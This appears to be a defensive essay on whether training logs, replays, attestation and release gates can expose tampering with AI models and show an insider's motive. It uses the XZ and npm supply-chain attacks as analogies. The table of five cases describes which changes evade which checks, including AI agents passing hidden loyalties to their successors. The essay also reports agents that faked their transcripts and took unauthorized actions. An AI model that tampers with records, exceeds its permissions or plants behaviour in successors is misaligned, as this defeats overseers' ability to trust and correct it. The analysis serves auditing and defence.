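METR's investigation mainly covered July 7 to July 13, and its findings appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The useful entry here would list the commands that actually ran. It would be written by the service that ran them and stored where the agents could not reach it. A program could compare that list with each agent's transcript and report any difference.

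International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. By September 1, most were running again, while others still awaited manual review or newer monitoring tools.

Nobody in these incidents is known to have hidden a new behavior in a model's weights, as Moreau does. Most of the incidents also had obvious effects, such as unstable training or absurd answers. A change that nobody noticed would not have made the news, so we can infer little from these cases about how often insiders succeed.

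### Five cases

The table shows what an investigator would find for five kinds of change, assuming that outside witnesses countersign the log, replays are exact, nobody has extracted a chip's signing key, and the attacker doesn't control the release gate.

| Change | Log | Replay | Hardware attestation | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared examples added to an approved run | Nothing wrong, if the training program records the approved hash | A mismatch, if a replayed step used the examples | A wrong dataset hash or launch measurement | Loads the model, unless it also requires a quote or a full replay |
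| Checkpoint swapped after the run | The hash that the served file should have | A match, but only for the approved weights | No valid quote for the swapped file | Refuses the file |
| Poisoned dataset, properly declared | The dataset's source and approvers | A match | A valid quote | Loads the model |
| Change ordered by an executive, with every signature in place | Who signed and when, but perhaps not who gave the order | A match | A valid quote | Loads the model |
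| AI agent alters its successor's training | The agent's edit, if the logging service sees it and the agent has its own identity | A mismatch if the change is undeclared; a match if it is in approved data | A wrong hash or measurement if the change is undeclared; a valid quote if it is in approved data | Refuses unapproved files; loads models trained on approved data |

**Undeclared examples.** The log and the gate both depend on what the training program writes, so a program that misreports its data gets past both. Random replay will probably catch the examples if Moreau spreads them out, but not if they are all in one step. Attestation covers every step, so a company that already attests its fine-tuning runs should have the gate require a valid attestation quote, which would stop the model before any user reached it. Without attestation, the gate could require a full replay, which is affordable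 for most fine-tuning runs.

**A swapped checkpoint** is the easiest change to expose, because both files still exist and anyone with access can hash them. But without a gate, the wrong file stays in use until somebody checks. A swap in the middle of a run is a little harder to find. The hash of the weights at the start of one segment won't match the hash at the end of the previous segment, unless the attacker falsifies both entries. In that case, only replaying the earlier segment will show that it doesn't produce the new weights.

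**A poisoned dataset that the insider declares** passes every check, because each check compares the run with the data the approvers signed for. Once a search of the data or a comparison of the weights raises suspicion, investigators can use the log to list every later model that inherited the change.

A change ordered by an executive also passes the technical checks, but the approvals may look odd. If Adeyemi and Lindqvist both signed off on 1.28 million examples four minutes after the request, they can't have reviewed the data. If the executive gave the order by phone, the log will show only Adeyemi's and Lindqvist's names. The approval form should therefore record who requested the change and any objections, and a copy should go directly to a holder outside the executive's control. The New York Times could test the effect of Grok's authorized changes because the prompts were short and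 public, but few outsiders will be able to test changes to a confidential dataset.

**An AI agent and its successor.** *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives a reason for some optimism. A secretly loyal model can help its principal in many ways during ordinary work, but to pass on its loyalty it has to influence its successor's development, whether through the training data, checkpoints, reinforcement learning, system prompt or design decisions. A good log already records most of these. If the agent edits the code without permission, it leaves the same evidence as undeclared examples do, and if it replaces a file, it leaves the same evidence as a swapped checkpoint.

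The hardest case to expose is an agent whose job is to write training data and who writes it slightly differently. If that data is approved, every check passes. The amount of data needed may make the change easier to find. If a loyalty takes about 60,000 examples, as it did for Lamerton and Roger, those examples would make up nearly one in twenty of a dataset of 1.28 million, so someone who read 100 at random would almost certainly see at least one. Recognizing it would still be difficult if the data looked harmless. An AI model that checks the data might also share the loyalty, if an earlier attempt to pass it on succeeded.

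### Finding out who did it

A record can show that the weights changed without showing who changed them. Suppose a program hashes a stored checkpoint every hour, and the hash is correct at 18:00 but wrong at 19:00. Six accounts had permission to write to the file, and two of them were active in that hour. The investigator can focus on those two accounts, but someone other than their owners may have used them. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, Chinese operatives steal the login details of several pre-training engineers. Even a flawless log of that attack would name the engineers instead of the operatives.

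Investigators can use evidence from outside the log to tell whether an account's owner or a thief made a change. It might show which laptop connected, whether somebody touched the engineer's physical security key, and whether the engineer was in the building. If an AI agent made the edit, the investigator also needs the instructions it received, because an engineer may have told it to make the change. The accused needs this evidence as much as the company does. The ByteDance intern denied the allegations, and signed records of who changed which file could have supported either side.

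A company can also trace a change to an insider after failing to prevent it. xAI could date the May change to within minutes and blame an employee, but its review process had not stopped that employee. In February, readers had only Babuschkin's word that Musk was not involved. A signed change request held by someone outside xAI could have confirmed who asked for the line, but not whether anybody had suggested it in private.

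The gate is the only mechanism in the table that stops a bad model before it reaches users. A training service that refuses unapproved data can stop the change even earlier. Logs, replays and quotes reveal a change only when someone checks them, and by then the model may have been in use for months.

### Whether records deter anyone

An insider is less likely to make an improper change if they expect the records to expose it, identify them and lead to a penalty. ByteDance penalized the intern by dismissing them, reporting the matter to their university and suing them. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that suing an intern, and for such a large sum, is unusual in China. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these penalties discouraged anyone else.

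The xAI case is discouraging. In February, the company publicly blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change that users had quickly found, and three months later somebody made another. This is only one company, and whoever made the second change may have thought it was harmless or expected nobody to trace it.

Senior executives have less to fear from discovery because they influence what happens next. An employee recruited by a foreign government may plan to leave the country before the next audit. To deter such an employee, a company needs fast checks more than severe penalties.

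AI agents may react to checks differently from people. METR found that the agents in the July incident worked on faking their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. Since expecting a check can lead agents to tamper with the record rather than give up, the record has to be kept where they cannot alter it.

Many banks require staff in sensitive jobs to take two weeks off in a row, because some frauds can't stay hidden when a colleague does the work. Similarly, an AI company could have a different engineer run each training pipeline for two weeks a year. If the pipeline depends on a file or a manual step that only its usual owner knows about, the substitute is likely to find it.

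### False alarms and honest researchers

Most alarms will have innocent causes. Fina blamed its false certificates on a wrongly entered address, and xAI blamed its July failure on old instructions. GPUs also occasionally make errors that look like false training steps.

Suppose a company starts 2,000 training runs a week, most of them small experiments, and 1% differ from their log entries for harmless reasons. That makes 1,040 false alarms a year. If one malicious run a year also raises an alarm, any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being the real one. Treating each alarm as an accusation would be unfair to researchers and would soon lead them to hide their mistakes.

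A program can settle most of these alarms by repeating the step or checking whether the engineer loaded an older approved version of the same dataset. If it settled 95% of them, people would review one a week. Without such filtering, people may not use the alarms. Cloudflare, for example, did not enable its noisy certificate alerts for some of its own domains.

Approvals also take time. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every run in this example, approvals would take 1,333 hours a week, the work of 33 full-time employees. Limiting approvals to the 20 runs a week whose weights might reach users would cut that to about 13 hours. The other runs would need only an automatic log entry. Google's rule for its Borg system suggests that even a very large company can require approval for all ordinary software that goes into production.

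The burden would be heaviest for safety researchers, because their work can look exactly like an attack. Any useful data filter would flag the projects of Sheshadri and colleagues and of Lamerton and Roger, who deliberately gave models hidden behaviors or loyalties. A company could approve such a project once and mark all its models "research only" in the log, so that the researchers wouldn't have to explain every alarm. The mark should pass automatically to every model trained or compressed from those models, and to any dataset those models write. If Moreau used a safety project as cover for a backdoored model, the gate would then block that model and its descendants from being served.

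## What the records cannot show about intent

A safety researcher who trains a backdoored model for an experiment and an insider who trains one to use against customers could leave almost the same log entries. The argument that such entries can't settle why someone changed a model has four steps:

1. A training record contains what people and programs did, when they did it, which files they used, who signed, and what purpose they stated.
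2. A person can do, sign and state exactly the same things for an honest reason or a corrupt one.
3. The two reasons then leave the same record.
4. Someone who has only the record therefore can't tell which reason was the real one.

Step 2 is the weak point, because some changes have hardly any honest use. If an insider teaches a model to reveal passwords whenever it reads a secret phrase, and no approved safety project explains it, the data alone are nearly enough to establish what the insider intended. Step 2 holds best for changes that companies also make for good reasons, such as adjusting how a model talks about a business.

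### One run, two reasons

Suppose an AI company's assistant criticizes Halden, an invented supermarket chain, in 38% of its answers about the chain, compared with an average of 22% for nine similar chains. Moreau files a request to correct the difference, and Adeyemi and Lindqvist approve a dataset of 5,000 examples. After fine-tuning, the rate for Halden falls to 23%.

In one version, Moreau found the difference in a routine test and wanted to fix it. In the other, Halden's owner had a large stake in the AI company and asked an executive for gentler treatment. The executive phoned Moreau, who looked for a justification and found the same 38%.

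The two versions of the story differ only in a phone call that nobody logged. The request, dataset, code, seed and signatures are identical, and if training repeats exactly, so are the weights. A replay, a hardware quote, a zero-knowledge proof or a comparison of the weights would give the same result for both versions, because each works from the same files. Even a perfect test of the model's behavior would find no difference.

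Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts this in numbers:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the motive is corrupt ÷ chance of the evidence if it is honest)

If both motives are equally likely to produce the entry, the fraction is 1. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that Moreau was corrupt still has the same odds after checking every signature.

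### Malicious software with valid signatures

Malicious software has already been released with valid signatures. The best-known case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a file compression library that many Linux systems use. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack from October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless improvement. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained that the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and said he should hand over the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

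Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored releases. The signatures correctly tied the files to the maintainer who had made them, but that maintainer was the attacker.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code) in Jia Tan's 2.6 years of work on the project. Most of the rest was documentation and translation. They compared the apparent purpose of each activity with what it gave the attacker. Adding tests looked like quality improvement, but it provided a place to hide the attack code. Moving the project to GitHub looked like modernization, but it made Jia Tan the project's owner there. In hindsight, they find some of this behavior suspicious, but they concede that it's often impossible to distinguish from that of a keen and skilled volunteer.

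A better record might have exposed part of the attack. One line of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so a comparison would have found it. But release files for such projects normally contain extra material, so the difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had become slow. In one test, a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He then read the code and announced the xz backdoor on a security mailing list. Liguori (2024) quoted the full announcement in a reply, *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The code's behavior left little doubt about its author's intentions.

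In 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance, meaning signed statements of which system built them and from which source. On May 11, someone released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building websites. SLSA (2026), the industry framework for securing how software gets built, explains how:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
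2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files. They copied its login token from memory and used it to publish the packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript software.

The signed statements correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service, and nobody could distinguish them from the statements on legitimate releases. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker published everything within six minutes and never stole TanStack's npm credentials.

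According to SLSA, the provenance that npm provides reaches only Build Level 2, although several reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 does not require a build service to stop builds from interfering with one another. A Level 3 service would have blocked this attack, but even Level 3 doesn't ensure that the source code is well-intentioned.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that, less than three weeks later, an attacker took over a GitHub account through an infected code editor extension and put malicious code into 32 packages. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, says that the account belonged to a Red Hat employee, that the attacker bypassed code review, and that these packages, too, had valid provenance. The commits carried the employee's name, so anyone who inferred a motive from it would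 have blamed a victim of the attack.

### Signs that point to a motive

Records can still provide indirect evidence of motive. A sign is useful to the extent that corrupt people leave it more often than honest people do, so an investigator has to weigh each sign against its innocent explanations.

The most telling sign of intent is usually a purpose, filed before the run, that the data contradict. Moreau's request for job 90112 gave its purpose as better answers about invoices and refunds, so 250 examples praising one supplier would need explaining. Jia Tan left a similar contradiction on March 9, 2024, when he updated two files that contained the attack code because the backdoor was causing errors in a testing tool. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, his note on the change said it was meant to make the test files easier to reproduce.

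Honest engineers also sometimes state the wrong purpose for a change, for instance by copying last month's request, but careless mistakes rarely benefit one particular company. An insider can avoid a contradiction between the stated purpose and the actual change by writing something as vague as "improve answers about businesses", so approvers have good reason to send vague requests back.

Concealment can be almost as strong a sign of intent. The script that installed the XZ backdoor worked only when building packages for certain Linux systems, and Freund suspected that its author wanted to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Yet honest people also erase things. During the cleanup, Collin overwrote part of the public history of a related project and deleted two harmless commits by Jia Tan. GitHub had disabled the project's pages, and Collin had continued working from a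 copy that lacked those commits. He explains this openly, but someone who saw only the deletion could have taken it for a cover-up. GitHub also closed every open proposal and wrongly listed Collin as the person who had closed them.

A skipped review is weaker evidence, because emergencies also cause it. Ojewale and colleagues include emergency fixes, and who authorized them, among the facts an investigator needs. If half of all corrupt runs skip review and only 2% of honest ones do, a skipped review multiplies the odds that a run is corrupt by 25. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 25 to 1,000, a probability of about 2.4%. That is enough reason to ask the engineer about the skipped review, but not to accuse them.

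Unusual timing tends to be even weaker evidence of intent. Jia Tan introduced the backdoor shortly before major Linux releases, when the project was busy, and Przymus and Durieux think this was deliberate. But honest developers also hurry to meet those deadlines. Events that shouldn't occur together are more useful. Both of the TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes. Outsiders noticed it after about 20 minutes and told TanStack. Even that alert would have shown only that something was wrong, not whether anyone at TanStack meant harm.

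An investigator can easily overcount the evidence when several signs appear together. Suppose half of corrupt runs start at night, compared with 5% of honest ones. If a run both skipped review and started at night, the investigator might multiply the odds by another 10 and get 250 to 1,000, or a 20% chance of corruption. But if the honest runs that skip review are emergencies, and half of all emergencies happen at night, the start time adds no information beyond the skipped review, and the chance is still 2.4%.

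A repeated pattern is harder to explain innocently. Suppose Halden's owner controls one in ten of the companies that the assistant often discusses, and all four of Moreau's corrections in a year help those companies. If Moreau had picked companies at random, the chance of this would be 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. Moreau may still have an innocent reason, such as being responsible for a single industry. The model may also have treated those companies worst, which an investigator can check by measuring how the original model treated all the companies, including those nobody complained about.

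Freund also reasoned from a pattern. He thought it less likely that an attacker had hijacked Jia Tan's computer, because the activity had lasted several weeks and Jia Tan had written to various mailing lists about the supposed fixes. This evidence came from conduct over time and from messages outside the code, and a training log would contain only part of such evidence.

Besides recording who asked for a change, the approval form could ask whether that person stands to gain from it, which would make a corrupt motive harder to hide. In the second Halden story, Moreau would then have to name the executive or lie. Nobody could spot the lie by reading the log, but an investigator could compare the answer with phone records, and a colleague could contradict it. Records support but can't replace the three things that Ojewale and colleagues say accountability requires: identifiable people, some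 way of questioning them, and possible consequences.

### Authorized, legitimate and good

Motive is also easy to confuse with whether the change followed the company's rules, whether those rules were legitimate, and whether the result is good. The answers to those three questions can come in almost any combination, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Authorized? | Legitimate rules? | Good result? |
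|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau corrects dangerous medical advice without waiting for approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moreau secretly adds 250 examples that favor a supplier | No | Yes | No |
| Two careful reviewers approve a dataset that makes the model worse | Yes | Yes | No |
| An executive abolishes the second approval to get their own way, then approves a change that favors an investor | Yes | No | No |
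| The same executive uses the same power to correct a real bias | Yes | No | Yes |

Records are best at answering the first question, but the current SLSA specification shows the limits of that answer. It defines the integrity of source code partly as meaning that the code represents "the intent of the producer" and that everyone followed the expected processes. Code is therefore compared with whatever the organization wanted. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders in an organization that its customers already trust, but it doesn't address an organization that makes malicious software on purpose.

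SLSA gives the example of SpySheriff, a program that claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious. A complete and honest record of how SpySheriff's makers built it would have shown them following their own plan. An earlier draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, also excludes a producer who submits bad code while following every proper process. It calls trust in the producer "an important but separate property from integrity".

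The same limit applies to a training log. If an AI company's rules let one executive approve any change, every entry that executive signs is authorized. The log cannot show whether the company should have such rules, which depends on who holds power over the model and who can hold them to account.

Disclosure is a partial test of intent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can address open loyalties, such as instructions in a published description of how a model should behave. If a company announced the Halden correction together with the owner's stake, its customers could object or leave, but its record would be just as complete if it signed the correction internally and told nobody.

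Even when loyalties are disclosed, people disagree about which ones are acceptable. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks have editorial policies, social media platforms moderate content, and employers restrict what their staff may say. They argue that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in such organizations, and that autonomous AI systems could remove it.

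Dillingham and colleagues want models used by government to put loyalty to the law and the Constitution before loyalty to any executive branch official, so an official's approval would not make a change legitimate in their view. They also cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. If officials pressed an AI company in the same way, the company's employees would sign the change, and the log might contain no trace of the pressure.

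Judging whether the result is fair is a separate task. The Halden correction brought the rate of criticism close to the average, but if Halden has sold more spoiled food than the other nine chains, the original 38% may have been fair. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people hold incompatible views of what counts as balanced, at least in politics, so developers don't have an agreed target to train toward. The right figure is the same in both versions of the story, because both produced the same model.

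A company can therefore often decide what to do with a model without knowing anyone's motive. It can withdraw weights that nobody approved, or that behave badly, even if the engineer meant well. It needs to know more about motive to decide how to treat the engineer and how much of the engineer's other work to recheck. On the day of Freund's announcement, Liguori advised people to distrust even older XZ releases, because an attacker with the signing key could have altered them. Collin then had to review nearly three years of commits to find the eight malicious ones.

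One contributor's motive remains in dispute. In June 2023, someone using the name Hans Jansen proposed a small speed improvement to XZ that the backdoor later depended on. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that the change could have been innocent by itself. It also notes that Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and otherwise left no trace online. A year later, Przymus and Durieux still found it unclear whether the improvement was genuine or part of the attack. The project removed it anyway, to make the code easier to maintain.
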